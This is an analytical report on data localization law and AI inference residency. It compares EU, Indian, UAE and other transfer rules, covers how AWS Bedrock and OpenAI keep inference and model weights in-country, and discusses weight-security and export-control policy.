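The appeal was still pending in November 2026, when Duball (2026) reported in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* that more than 3,700 entities were taking part in the framework.

On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court decided in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) at will. The FTC enforces companies' promises under the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, and the adequacy decision relied in part on the FTC's independence, according to Mondaq's *Supreme Court Decision Raises New Questions For EU-US Data Transfers* (2026). On 31 July the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, asked the Commission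 to examine the consequences. Hunton's *EDPB Calls for Review of EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2026) notes that the framework remains in effect unless the Commission changes its decision or a court annuls it. On 1 December the Swedish law firm Delphi confirmed in *Trump V. Slaughter* (2026) that the adequacy decision was still valid.

It is disputed whether AI providers could still rely on standard contractual clauses if the framework fell. Louisa Klingvall, a Commission official quoted by Duball, argues that the American ruling mainly concerns the framework's commercial side, not government access to data, and leaves the other transfer tools unaffected. Mondaq's *Trump v. Slaughter* reports the opposing view of Max Schrems, the Austrian lawyer whose cases brought down both earlier arrangements. He argues that companies' assessments of American law also assume an independent FTC, so the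 clauses may have the same flaw.

If the Court of Justice based an annulment only on the FTC's loss of independence, companies would have a good argument for continuing transfers under the clauses. An objection to surveillance would be harder to deal with by contract. In its 2021 recommendations on protecting transferred data, the European Data Protection Board could not envisage an effective technical safeguard for cloud providers that need data in readable form in countries whose authorities have excessive powers of access. This includes ordinary AI inference, because the accelerators need the prompt in plaintext.

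Experience after 2020 suggests that annulling the EU's adequacy decision for the United States would not stop transfers immediately. No such decision was in force for three years, and many companies continued to send data there under standard contractual clauses. But in May 2023 the Irish regulator fined Meta 1.2 billion euros for doing so and ordered it to suspend the transfers. If regulators enforced a future annulment as strictly against AI providers, the GDPR's conditions on transfers would come close to a ban on sending personal data to the United States for inference. Moving the accelerators to Frankfurt would still not settle whether American law applies to the company that runs them.

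### The five laws compared

| Law | Must a copy stay in the country? | May data also be processed abroad? | On what conditions? | Does the text mention AI models, weights or the place of inference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia: Law 152-FZ, Art. 18(5), as amended in 2014 and 2025 | Yes, for Russian citizens' data | Yes on the narrow reading; almost never on the broad one | Collection into a Russian database first, then notice to the regulator. Exceptions include treaties, courts, public bodies and journalism | Not in Art. 18(5) |
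| China: Cybersecurity Law (2017); Personal Information Protection Law (2021), Arts. 36–40 | Yes, for critical infrastructure, state bodies and companies above a size threshold | Yes | Security assessment, certification or standard contract, depending on the sender and the data. Small exports and some contracts are exempt | AI in general, yes; weights and place of inference, no |
| Saudi Arabia: Personal Data Protection Law, Art. 29; transfer regulation of 2024 | Not under Art. 29 | Yes | Adequate protection abroad or safeguards such as standard clauses; risk assessment for sensitive or continuous transfers | Not in Art. 29 |
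| Vietnam: Law on Data (2024); Law on Personal Data Protection (2025), Art. 20 | No general duty in these two laws; a 2022 cybersecurity decree added one for Vietnamese companies | Yes | Impact assessment within 60 days of the first transfer, with exemptions; separate rules for "important" and "core" data | AI in general, yes (Art. 30 of the 2025 law); that law does not mention weights or the place of inference |
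| European Union: GDPR, Arts. 44–50 | No | Yes | Adequacy decision, safeguards such as standard clauses, or a narrow exception | No |

The GDPR may soon mention AI. On 21 October 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, backed an article that would presume companies have a legitimate interest in processing personal data for AI. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026), which relies largely on Schrems's organization noyb, reports that the Council also wants to narrow the definition of personal data. The European Parliament has not yet adopted a position. The proposed GDPR article would cover whether a company may process data for AI, not where, though a narrower definition of personal data would leave fewer prompts subject to Chapter V.

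### When a prompt sent abroad counts as a transfer

AI providers often promise "zero retention", meaning they delete the prompt and the answer as soon as the request is complete. This reduces the harm from a later breach, but the request may still count as a transfer.

The GDPR's definition of processing in Article 4 includes consultation, use and disclosure by transmission as well as storage. The regulation does not define "transfer", so the European Data Protection Board set out a three-part test in guidelines completed in 2023. A transfer takes place when a company subject to the GDPR discloses personal data, or otherwise makes them available, to another company, and the recipient is outside the European Economic Area. The test has no minimum duration, so a French hospital that sends a patient's notes to a separate AI company's server in Ohio makes a transfer even if the server reads the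 notes only to answer and erases them a second later.

In January 2025, the EU's General Court applied similar reasoning to a single IP address. A man in Germany had clicked "Sign in with Facebook" on a European Commission website, which made his browser send the address to Meta in the United States. The court ruled that the Commission had transferred the data unlawfully under the parallel regulation for EU institutions, and awarded him 400 euros.

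The Court of Justice is considering a related case about websites that load fonts from Google, which sends visitors' IP addresses to the United States. On 5 November 2026 Advocate General Szpunar, who advises the court, concluded that such an address can be personal data if the recipient has means reasonably likely to be used to identify the visitor. But he advised against compensation for people who deliberately and automatically provoke violations, according to Hunton's *Advocate General Issues Opinion on Dynamic IP Addresses and GDPR Compensation Claims* (2026). His opinion does not bind the court or define a transfer, but the dispute shows that a transmission lasting a fraction of a second can lead to litigation.

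Vietnam's law is more explicit. Article 20 treats using a foreign platform to process data collected in Vietnam as a transfer, whether or not the platform keeps anything. Encrypting the data does not change this, because Article 12 provides that encrypted personal data are still personal data.

Zero retention could matter in Russia because Article 18(5) refers to databases. A bank could argue that an accelerator's working memory, which holds a prompt for a few seconds, is not a database. The argument would be weaker if the provider kept logs to detect abuse, as OpenAI does by default on its API.

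The sender's identity can also matter. If a customer in Hanoi types her question directly into a foreign chatbot, she is transferring her own data, and Article 20 exempts her from the impact assessment. Similarly, the European guidelines do not count people giving their own data directly to a company abroad as a transfer. If the same customer asks her bank's assistant and the bank sends the question abroad, the bank must comply with the transfer rules.

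Data can still be transferred across borders when inference runs in-country. Under the European guidelines, access from abroad can count as a transfer. An American company whose engineers in California can read prompts on a server in Paris may therefore still need a legal ground under Chapter V. To avoid this, the customer would have to restrict foreign logins as well as choose the server's location.

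### Where the demand for local inference comes from

A bank that tells an AI provider "the law requires local inference" may be relying on a sector regulator's rules, which can be stricter than data protection law. Saudi banks have needed approval from the central bank to transfer data to cloud data centres abroad, and a commentator for DataGuidance called the process "complicated and protracted" for most of them, despite their experienced compliance staff. This account predates the current transfer regulation, but it shows how a rule that permits exports can still make a local data centre more attractive. India's central bank has gone further and required companies to store payment data only in India.

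Government buyers can specify in their contracts where data is stored and processed. A standard clause in US Department of Defense cloud contracts requires the supplier to keep government data in the United States or its outlying areas, unless the contracting officer approves another location. The supplier has to comply even if no general law restricts where it processes data. A ministry in another country can require in-country inference in the same way, and can drop the requirement without a change in the law.

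Lawyers' caution has a similar effect where the wording of a law is uncertain. A Russian bank that keeps inference in the country unnecessarily pays for accelerators and may have to use a weaker model, but one that sends prompts abroad has broken the law if the regulator adopts the broad reading that EPAM fears. A lawyer asked only about legal risk will tend to recommend the local option.

Legal advice in Europe has so far been less drastic. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, the lawyers writing on Mondaq advised companies to review which data they send to the United States, on what legal basis, and what they would rely on if the framework fell, but did not recommend moving processing to Europe. OpenAI nevertheless sells in-region inference there, so presumably at least some of its customers want more than the GDPR requires.

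The strictest localization laws may have the least effect on where frontier weights go. OpenAI and Anthropic do not list Russia or mainland China among the countries they serve. Such a law there gives a bank a reason to choose a domestic or open-weight model, but does not bring a copy of either company's weights into the country.

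## India: from stored payment data to Claude and OpenAI models in Mumbai and Hyderabad

Russia and China have strict localization rules and no service from OpenAI or Anthropic. India's rules are milder, and in 2026 both developers began offering models that process Indian customers' prompts inside the country. An Indian bank has to consider a 2018 central bank order on payment data and a 2023 law on personal data. Neither generally requires the bank to process data in India.

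### Payment data: stored in India, processed anywhere

On 6 April 2018 the Reserve Bank of India, the country's central bank, sent a circular, *Storage of Payment System Data* (2018), to payment system operators and banks of all sizes. It noted that electronic payments were growing and depended on technology. Its main requirement, quoted in the law firm Freshfields' summary, *Reserve Bank of India catches the localised data bug*, was to store all payment data "in a system only in India". The Reserve Bank wanted "unfettered supervisory access" to the full end-to-end details of each transaction. Companies could store data abroad if it concerned the foreign part of an international payment.

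The word "only" makes the circular stricter than a rule requiring a local copy, but it restricts where data are stored. In June 2019 the Reserve Bank of India's *Frequently Asked Questions* confirmed that companies may process payments outside India. They must then delete the data from the foreign systems and bring the data back to India within one business day or 24 hours of processing the payment, whichever is earlier. For an international payment, they may also keep a copy of the Indian part of the data abroad if they need one.

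Suppose a bank in Mumbai uses the same kind of assistant as the Tokyo bank, and a customer asks why she paid a fee on a transfer. The bank sends the transfer details to a model in Ohio, which answers in a few seconds. If the provider deletes the prompt and answer immediately, no payment data remain abroad when the deadline passes. If the provider keeps them in its abuse logs for 30 days, as OpenAI may by default on its own API, the bank misses the deadline by weeks. Under this rule, the provider's data retention therefore matters more than the location of its accelerators.

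A cautious lawyer might still prefer local inference. The Reserve Bank's permission covers the processing of payments, but the customer is asking about a payment that has already gone through. The bank would have to argue that explaining an old fee counts as processing a payment, and show an inspector that a foreign server had deleted the data in time. If the model runs in India and the provider keeps no data abroad, the bank can avoid both problems.

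### Personal data: free to leave unless the government objects

The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 covers all kinds of digital personal data, including customers' names and patients' records. *From data localisation to AI localisation* (Shivam, 2026) explains that India has no blanket rule requiring personal data to stay in the country. The Act lets the central government restrict transfers to countries or territories it names. This is the opposite of the GDPR's default, which allows transfers outside the European Economic Area only if certain conditions are met. An Indian hospital may send a patient's notes abroad unless the government has restricted the destination or a stricter sector rule applies.

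The government finalised the rules under the Act in November 2025. One provision comes closer to localization by letting the government specify personal data that "significant data fiduciaries" must not transfer out of India. These are organizations that the government designates because of, for example, the volume or sensitivity of the data they handle. If the government specified medical records, a designated hospital chain could use a foreign developer's model on those records only if the model ran in India.

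These powers affect a bank's choice of AI provider only once the government uses them. Organizations also have until 13 May 2027 to comply fully with the Act and its rules, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips, cited by Mboizi (2026) in *AWS Adds GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna to Amazon Bedrock in India*. Anthropic's Indian service started seven months before that date.

### The models offered in India

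Both developers reach Indian customers through Amazon Bedrock, a service of Amazon's cloud company, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Bedrock offers models from many developers through a common interface. AWS groups its data centres by area into "Regions", two of them in India, in Mumbai and Hyderabad.

Earlier in 2026, AWS's *Access Anthropic Claude models in India on Amazon Bedrock* introduced a service that accepted requests for Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 in the Mumbai and Hyderabad Regions. The service used "global" routing, which allows AWS to process a request in any of its commercial Regions worldwide, so inference for a bank connecting to Claude in Mumbai might take place on another continent.

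OpenAI's models got India-only routing before Anthropic's. AWS announced it on 18 August in *Amazon Bedrock now supports OpenAI models in India* (2026) for GPT-5.6 Terra, a general-purpose model, and GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and cheaper model for high-volume work. Anthropic had promised in-country inference earlier that month, and on 5 October it announced that the service was available for Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5. Reliance, an industrial group, and CRED, a financial technology company, were among the companies that had tested it privately, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic brings in-country Claude inference to India via Amazon Bedrock*.

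### How Bedrock chooses between the cities

To keep inference in India, the Mumbai bank's software must request Claude Opus 5 by the name "in.anthropic.claude-opus-5". This name selects an inference profile, a list of the Regions where Bedrock may process the request. AWS's *Claude Opus 5* lists only Mumbai and Hyderabad for this profile, whichever of the two receives the request.

AWS's *Introducing India cross-Region inference for OpenAI GPT-5.6 models on Amazon Bedrock* describes the next steps for OpenAI's models. The bank must have permission to use the model in both cities, and if it has blocked either city, the request can fail. Bedrock then chooses a city based on available capacity. If it chooses Hyderabad, the encrypted prompt travels there from Mumbai over Amazon's own network, and accelerators in Hyderabad compute the answer. AWS logs and bills the request in Mumbai, where it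 arrived.

The log includes a field that names the Region where inference ran. AWS describes this as an auditable record that inference stayed in India. The field is only the provider's own statement, like the location field in responses from Anthropic's API.

AWS's *Supported Regions and models for inference profiles* advises customers with residency requirements to check a profile's list of destinations rather than rely on a prefix such as "in" or "us". The "us" profile for Claude Opus 5, for example, also accepts requests from Calgary, which Bedrock may process either in Calgary or in the United States. AWS promises never to change the destinations of a profile tied to a geography. If it opened a third Indian Region, it might create a new profile, and customers would have to switch to it.

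The choice of profile also affects what AWS may keep abroad. Bedrock does not store prompts and answers by default, but for certain models, including GPT-5.6, AWS retains content that its abuse-detection software flags. With global routing, AWS may hold some of that content in a foreign Region, possibly past the Reserve Bank's deadline. A bank that handles payment data therefore has a reason to choose the Indian profile even though the Reserve Bank allows processing abroad.

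### Why both cities need the weights

AWS's descriptions of this routing do not mention model weights, but the weights must already be in both cities. Bedrock may send a prompt to either one at any moment, and the customer expects an answer within seconds.

AWS could perhaps load the weights in Hyderabad only at busy times. Transferring a model as large as Mistral Large 4 could take too long if a customer were already waiting in a chat, but AWS could start the transfer before a predictable peak. Hyderabad would still hold a complete set of weights whenever it served customers.

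If all five models follow this pattern, AWS holds at least ten copies of model weights in India. It may hold more, because a Region contains several data centres and AWS may run a model in more than one of them.

Localization explains only some of these copies. No Indian rule described above requires inference in two cities, and AWS calls the routing "primarily a capacity mechanism". One city can be enough, since AWS offers Claude Opus 5 in South Korea with inference confined to Seoul. A customer who wants inference to stay in India needs one copy of the model there, and the second copy lets AWS use spare accelerators in both cities.

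The launch dates also do not show when the weights first reached India. Global routing can use any commercial Region, including Mumbai and Hyderabad, so AWS may have run Claude there before October. The new profile commits AWS to processing the bank's prompts in India, which it can do only if the weights are there.

### What customers asked for, and what the law requires

Irina Ghose, Anthropic's managing director for India, explained the launch as a response to customers in regulated sectors, who she said had asked to use Claude on their most critical work with every request processed in the country. According to The Free Press Journal, she expected local inference to revive projects that customers had paused while waiting for it. OpenAI gave a similar reason. Nitin Bawankule, its head of enterprise sales in India, said in an Amazon press release that local inference was "a key part of adopting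 AI with confidence" for many organizations.

The Digital Personal Data Protection Act contains no general rule that data must be processed in India, though some accounts suggest it does. Rediff reported that Indian organizations had asked for local inference to comply with "local data processing norms" under the Act. In August, Anthropic had written of possible work with state governments, public health programmes and other agencies involving "personal data that cannot leave the country", a phrase that appears in NDTV's *Anthropic Announces Expansion In India, AI Agent Claude Now More Accessible*. This may be accurate for a particular agency, whose contracts or internal policy can forbid transfers as American defence contracts do, but it is not true of Indian personal data in general.

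The behaviour of Indian companies also suggests that the law allowed some uses of Claude without a guarantee that inference would stay in India. In August, two months before local inference began, *Claude AI Gets India Data Residency* (Shinde, 2026) listed Axis Bank, IndusInd Bank and the National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI) among the organizations already using Claude. NPCI created UPI, India's instant payment system, and the Reserve Bank's circular covers payment systems directly.

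They may have kept customer data out of those uses. Software development makes up 45.2 per cent of the work-related tasks that Indians bring to Claude.ai, Anthropic's own chat service, and a programmer can often get help with code without sharing anyone's payment history. Local inference would matter more to a bank that wanted to use AI to answer customers' questions about their accounts. Sandeep Dutta, who runs AWS in India and South Asia, similarly said that data residency decides whether regulated companies take AI beyond pilot projects.

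Customers also mentioned reasons unrelated to data protection. Reliance expected better performance and resilience as well as "regulatory alignment". Shivam points out that distance matters more for AI agents, which may call a model many times to complete one task. If each call to a distant country adds 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, an agent that makes 50 calls in sequence loses 5 to 10 seconds. But local inference does not always improve performance, because a smaller pool of accelerators can make a service more expensive or less reliable at busy times.

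Buying in-country inference does not by itself make a bank compliant either. Mboizi notes that Indian businesses still have to check how they collect, store and log data around the model. A bank that used Bedrock's Indian profile but copied its conversation logs to a server in Singapore could still break the Reserve Bank's storage rule.

The law therefore explains part of the demand in India. The Reserve Bank's rule makes local inference easier to defend to a supervisor, and the Act could allow future restrictions. But neither required Anthropic or OpenAI to bring weights into the country. They could have kept using global routing and accepted that some regulated customers would not use their models for sensitive work.

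### Models that Indian customers could not keep in India

The Indian service does not include every model the two developers sell. The most capable of the three models in Anthropic's 5 October announcement was Claude Opus 5, released on 24 July. Anthropic had already launched a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, elsewhere on 22 September (Reuters, *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026).

Anthropic's *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are* names the same three models, Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, for regional deployment in general, so this gap was not specific to India. The document gives no reason for leaving out newer models.

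OpenAI's largest GPT-5.6 model, Sol, was also missing from the Indian profiles. Indian customers could use it through global routing, which might send their prompts abroad. Mboizi reported in September that AWS had not explained the omission, and warned against assuming that price was the cause. The omission does not prove that Sol's weights were absent from India, since global routing may also use the Indian Regions.

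A bank that depends on in-country inference has to plan for such gaps. AWS warns that at least one of the regional profiles for Claude Opus 5 may not receive new models, but does not specify which. It promises to keep Opus 5 available until at least 24 July 2027. If AWS then withdrew the model and offered no successor in India, the bank would have to send its prompts abroad, use another developer's model or switch the assistant off.

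### Who holds the weights

An Indian bank cannot get the same promise by buying directly from Anthropic, because the API's inference setting, "inference_geo", offers only "us" and "global". Choosing "us" costs 10 per cent more than "global" on Claude 4.6 and later models. The setting does not work with Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the models available in India through Bedrock. OpenAI's own API does not offer inference in India either.

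Anthropic describes Bedrock as a partner-operated platform, meaning that AWS runs it. According to the 2025 version of AWS's guide to data protection in Bedrock, a developer delivers its model to AWS, which copies the software into accounts that its Bedrock team owns and operates. AWS keeps a separate account for each developer in every Region where Bedrock is available. Developers cannot access these accounts or see customers' prompts or answers.

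If the Indian service works in the same way, AWS holds the Claude weights in Mumbai and Hyderabad, and Anthropic cannot log in to the systems that run them. Anthropic still owns the model and decides by contract what AWS may do with it. But Anthropic depends on AWS to keep the weights secret by keeping intruders out, controlling AWS staff and deleting old versions. The Mumbai bank benefits because Anthropic's engineers in California cannot read customers' questions.

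AWS was already running Claude in the United States and Europe, so the Indian launch did not give the weights to a new company. With the launch, AWS committed to running them at sites where Indian law applies to the buildings and staff. As an American company, AWS is still subject to American law. An Indian authority that wanted the weights could pressure AWS locally, and AWS would have to decide how to respond under both countries' laws.

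The bank never receives the weights, so it loses the model if AWS withdraws it. Organizations that want more control have begun considering Indian alternatives. Shivam describes an agreement between Sarvam, an Indian AI company, and C-DAC, a government computing centre, to run Sarvam's models on C-DAC's machines for government and other strategic uses. If Sarvam's models were good enough for its work, a ministry could use this service to keep its prompts in India without a foreign developer's weights entering the country.

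## The United Arab Emirates: OpenAI's step from local storage to local inference

Indian customers who want OpenAI's models to run in their own country have to buy them through AWS. In the United Arab Emirates (UAE), OpenAI sells local inference directly to organizations that use ChatGPT or its API. At first, OpenAI promised only local storage there.

### From storage to inference

OpenAI first offered local data storage in Europe, where new customers of ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu, the versions for large organizations and universities, could store their content from 5 February 2025 (OpenAI, *Introducing data residency in Europe*, 2025). API customers could also have their requests processed there, so European data centres probably held some of OpenAI's weights by then.

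On 27 October 2025, OpenAI extended local storage to the other nine regions on its current list, including the UAE. On 16 January 2026, it began offering some ChatGPT customers inference on GPUs in the United States or Europe.

The UAE became OpenAI's third inference region. The press reported the launch in August 2026, for example in tbreak's *OpenAI UAE inference residency is live*, but OpenAI had already listed the UAE on its help page in early June. The step from storage to inference therefore took just over seven months. In late November the other seven storage regions still had no inference residency.

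Some UAE organizations were using OpenAI's products before they could keep inference in the country. In November 2025, OpenAI named the Abu Dhabi AI company G42, the sovereign wealth fund Mubadala and the financial technology company Tabby among them, according to Middle East AI News' *OpenAI now offers inference residency to UAE enterprise users*. Like the Indian banks that used Claude early, they may have kept sensitive data out of their prompts.

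Farouk El Hamzawi, who runs OpenAI's enterprise business in the region, said that local inference would support "institutions that need stronger regional assurances". tbreak mentions data localization requirements in government, healthcare and financial services, but does not name a law that requires inference to take place in the UAE.

### What stays in the country

OpenAI promises to perform "model inference (GPU execution) on customer content" in the chosen region. Customer content means what users put into the service and get back, such as prompts, files and answers. The promise also covers embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text so software can search it by meaning. The promise applies only to the features on OpenAI's list, including conversations, custom versions of ChatGPT and data analysis. A new feature has neither storage nor inference residency until OpenAI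 adds it to the list.

As with the Tokyo bank's assistant, work on ordinary processors may still take place abroad. Authentication exposes who logged in, but extracting text from a PDF exposes the entire document. A bank in Abu Dhabi could avoid sending its files abroad for this step by extracting the text itself and pasting it into the prompt.

The API has further gaps. OpenAI does not count the templates that developers write to set the format of an answer as customer content. The bank's template could therefore leave the country even if it had a field called "suspected fraud", though the answer that filled it in could not be stored abroad. OpenAI promises that requests to its American and European API addresses stay encrypted until they reach the chosen region, but there is no such promise in its guide for the UAE address. A bank that cared about this would have to ask OpenAI.

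Where inference can be guaranteed to take place also depends on how the bank buys ChatGPT. If it orders ChatGPT Enterprise through AWS's marketplace, it can store its content in the UAE but can get inference residency only in the United States. If it buys directly from OpenAI and turns on UAE inference later, the change applies only to new conversations. An employee who continued a chat about a loan from before the change would still have no guarantee that inference took place in the UAE.

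Residency costs nothing extra for ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu. API customers pay 10 per cent more for models released since 5 March 2026 and need special approval to select the UAE. OpenAI tells customers who want stricter controls to ask about "broader compute residency options", which it is still developing.

### Older models first

UAE customers initially had to accept an old model and several missing features. OpenAI has changed the list for ChatGPT several times:

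| Date of the list | Models with UAE inference | Main features missing |
|---|---|---|
| Early June 2026 | GPT-5.2 | Image generation; search of OpenAI's own index |
| End of August 2026 | GPT-5.2 | The same, plus ChatGPT Work, improved memory and GPT-Live |
| End of October 2026 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Luna | The same as in August |
| Late November 2026 | GPT-5.6 family | Search of OpenAI's own index, improved memory, GPT-Live and workspace agents |

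The API version of GPT-5.2 dates from 11 December 2025, so at the end of August 2026 UAE customers who wanted local inference had a model more than eight months old. AWS had just begun offering GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna with inference in India. The position had partly reversed by late November, when ChatGPT customers in the UAE had the whole GPT-5.6 family, including Sol, the largest model, which was missing from AWS's Indian profiles.

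The API list was shorter. In late November, OpenAI offered API customers inference in the UAE only on GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2. It offered no GPT-6 model there through either product and restricted GPT-6.1 Sol and Terra to American and European residency.

OpenAI does not explain the delay. It may have lacked accelerators in the UAE, needed time to test each model there, or preferred not to send its newest weights. The delay reduced what a thief could have gained from the UAE site. It also meant that a bank could not use OpenAI's best model without sending its prompts out of the country.

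### The weights behind the promise

OpenAI's residency pages refer to GPUs but never mention weights. One can infer from how models run that the weights are in the UAE, since the GPUs need them close by. OpenAI could not run half of the model's layers in Ohio instead, because those layers would also need GPUs, and it has promised that all GPU work on the prompt will happen in the region.

At least one full set of GPT-5.2's weights must therefore have been in the UAE by the time OpenAI served its first customer under the promise. If the GPT-5.6 family consists of Sol, Terra and Luna, the ChatGPT and API lists of late November together cover five models, so at least five sets of weights were in the country. There may be more if OpenAI runs a model at two sites.

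OpenAI does not name the data centre in its help pages. An obvious candidate is Stargate UAE, a large campus in Abu Dhabi that, according to tbreak, was starting to come online in phases when OpenAI announced local inference. But the timing does not show that OpenAI uses this site, since it could also rent GPUs elsewhere in the country.

### Why build in the Gulf

OpenAI announced the campus in May 2025 as its first large computing site outside the United States. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* names G42, Oracle, NVIDIA, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank as partners. They planned a one-gigawatt site and expected the first 200 megawatts (MW) in 2026. The UAE also agreed to invest in OpenAI's American data centres.

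Keeping UAE customers' prompts in the country requires only a tiny part of such a site. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved the export of 35,000 of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips to G42 and Humain, a Saudi AI company. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) describes this as enough for a 100 MW data centre in each country. Even if G42 received only half of the chips, it could fill more than 2,000 eight-GPU servers, and a single server can hold a model the size of Mistral Large 4. Local residency rules therefore explain very little of the campus's size, which depends mainly on how much work OpenAI wants to run there.

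Energy is one of the UAE's attractions. Rod Solaimani, who leads OpenAI's policy work in the region, said that talks with UAE officials began in 2023 and concerned whether there would be enough chips and energy to meet demand for AI, according to WAM's *UAE sets global model in harnessing AI for societal progress* (2026). In late 2024, Transformer, a publication about AI, described the shortage behind such talks. It cited a forecast by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that AI data centres worldwide would need 130 GW more power by 2030, while American generation would grow by only about 30 GW. Tim Fist, who co-wrote the forecast, pointed out that Gulf states had abundant natural resources, lighter permitting rules and experience of building power plants quickly. They also have plenty of money to invest.

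Distance is a weaker argument for local inference. OpenAI expects the campus to be able to serve people within 2,000 miles, up to half the world's population. A signal takes about 32 milliseconds to travel that far through fibre and back. Someone waiting several seconds for a reply would hardly notice the time saved over a more distant site, though it would add up for an AI agent that makes many requests. The campus could not serve a Saudi bank that had to keep inference in Saudi Arabia, even one close to Abu Dhabi.

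Transformer warned that refusing chips to Gulf states could push them towards China, and suggested that the United States might instead supply them on condition that buyers met security standards. This would give Washington some influence over sites that might otherwise use another country's technology.

The war with Iran, which began in 2026, has weakened the commercial case for building data centres in the UAE. Two writers at Just Security had modelled data centre costs using an average pre-war connection time of about 22 months for a 100 MW site in the UAE, compared with two years in the United States. They then added a six-month delay, a 10 per cent rise in construction costs other than computing equipment, and yearly war insurance at 0.5 per cent of the investment. Under those assumptions, building in the UAE was likely to earn less than building in the United States. The result depends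 on the assumptions, but none is extreme for a country under missile attack.

### Theft from an inference site

In 2024 RAND, an American research organization, proposed five security levels for model weights. Each level describes the strongest attacker a developer should be able to stop, from amateurs at level 1 to the highest-priority operations of the most capable states at level 5. The upper levels are harder to reach abroad because the host state may be one of those attackers. That state controls the police, the courts and the visas of the people who maintain the servers.

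Yusuf Mahmood, a research fellow at RAND, told Transformer that weights would be "significantly harder to adequately secure" if companies built abroad. Konstantin Pilz, a semiconductor researcher at the Special Competitive Studies Project, another American policy organization, agreed. One of his reasons was that American intelligence agencies are less able to investigate and prevent theft in other countries.

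Both men were discussing sites where companies would train models. A training site holds more secrets than an inference site, since it may also contain training data, training software and unreleased models. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) similarly considers the risks greatest at sites that develop frontier models, including those that run inference for research. A company that served only finished models from Abu Dhabi would expose much less of its work.

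The distinction does little to protect the finished model. An inference site holds the complete weights, and a thief who copied them could use the model without knowing how OpenAI trained it. Serving older models limits the loss from a theft, but OpenAI considerably narrowed the gap between its newest models and those served in the UAE when it brought the GPT-5.6 family there.

The foreign location adds more to the risk of theft by employees or technicians than to the risk of theft by hackers working over the internet. Hackers can attack a server in either Ohio or Abu Dhabi, so the UAE copy mainly gives them one more target, though American investigators would have more trouble following up a break-in there. The risk from employees and technicians depends more on location because the developer has to recruit local staff or rely on a partner's. Enclaves could limit what those people can read.

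The Brookings paper introduces a research project that is due to compare countries and types of computing over the following nine months. The paper itself does not measure any of these risks. Google's charity, Google.org, funds the project, and Google is one of the companies now allowed to import chips into the UAE without a licence. The paper's question is which assets companies can place in which countries and under what conditions, and it contains no argument against foreign data centres.

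### Legal orders and missiles

A host government that can legally compel a company to act does not need to steal from it. Brookings notes that governments may have legal powers to make companies disclose data or change how they operate. Even close allies may use these powers in ways that do not suit the United States. The paper leaves a country-by-country comparison for later, so it does not establish what a UAE court or ministry could demand from OpenAI.

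The government's powers could affect customers' data and OpenAI's weights differently. If OpenAI's staff in California held all the administrator passwords, local employees might be unable to comply with an order to hand over the weights. The government could still cut off the power or seize the servers, but neither would give it the weights if the disks were encrypted and the key was in California. If a local partner administered the running servers, however, it might be able to copy the weights in unencrypted form, and an order to the partner would then be a greater threat to the weights than a seizure.

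Brookings also worries that American companies could come to depend on one country. If they put a large share of their computing there, its government could threaten to close the sites during a dispute. OpenAI would keep its models, since it has other copies of the weights, but it would lose the accelerators and the customers it served from them. The threat becomes stronger as the site grows, so a few racks that serve local banks give the UAE much less influence than a gigawatt site that serves several continents.

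Iranian drones damaged three AWS data centres in the Middle East on 1 March 2026, according to Brookings. The attacks damaged the buildings and interrupted power, and water from the fire suppression systems caused further damage. Iranian state media claimed that the Revolutionary Guard had chosen the Bahrain data centre because it supported American military and intelligence operations.

OpenAI listed the UAE as an inference region despite Iranian strikes that had begun three months earlier. Iranian missiles hit Amazon's data centres in Bahrain again in July. Just Security reported that month that AWS servers in Bahrain and the UAE had been offline since early March, and that a Revolutionary Guard video had threatened Stargate UAE.

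A missile strike would probably not lead to the theft of OpenAI's weights, although a damaged building is harder to guard and rescuers or looters might remove disks. The more immediate problem would be lost service. If the only UAE site stopped working, a bank that required local inference could not use OpenAI's models until the site recovered. OpenAI could process the bank's prompts in Europe, but this would break the promise of local inference that the bank had paid for. To keep the service running inside the UAE, OpenAI would need a second site with a second copy of the weights, preferably far from the first.

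### The American rule on exporting weights

The US government briefly planned to require licenses for exporting the weights themselves. In January 2025, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which controls exports, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The rule took effect on 13 January, but companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it and until January 2026 to comply with some provisions (GAO, *B-337935*).

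The rule required a licence to export the weights of some closed models, whose developers keep the weights secret, if they were trained with at least 10^26 computational operations. Mistral Large 4 would have to generate roughly a thousand trillion tokens to perform that many operations. BIS exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight model. As open-weight models improved, the second exemption would have removed older closed models from the rule.

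American companies would not normally have needed a licence to run their own models abroad. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that an exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization let companies headquartered in the United States and certain allied countries export closed weights anywhere except countries under an arms embargo. BIS also planned strict security conditions for storing the most advanced models' weights abroad.

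The recipient's headquarters mattered as well. According to *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, the exception covered weights sent to companies whose headquarters, or whose parent's headquarters, were in the United States' allies and partners. OpenAI could probably have used it to send weights to its own servers in Abu Dhabi for inference, if it met the security conditions. Giving the weights to G42 would presumably have required a licence, because the rule did not treat the UAE as a favoured country.

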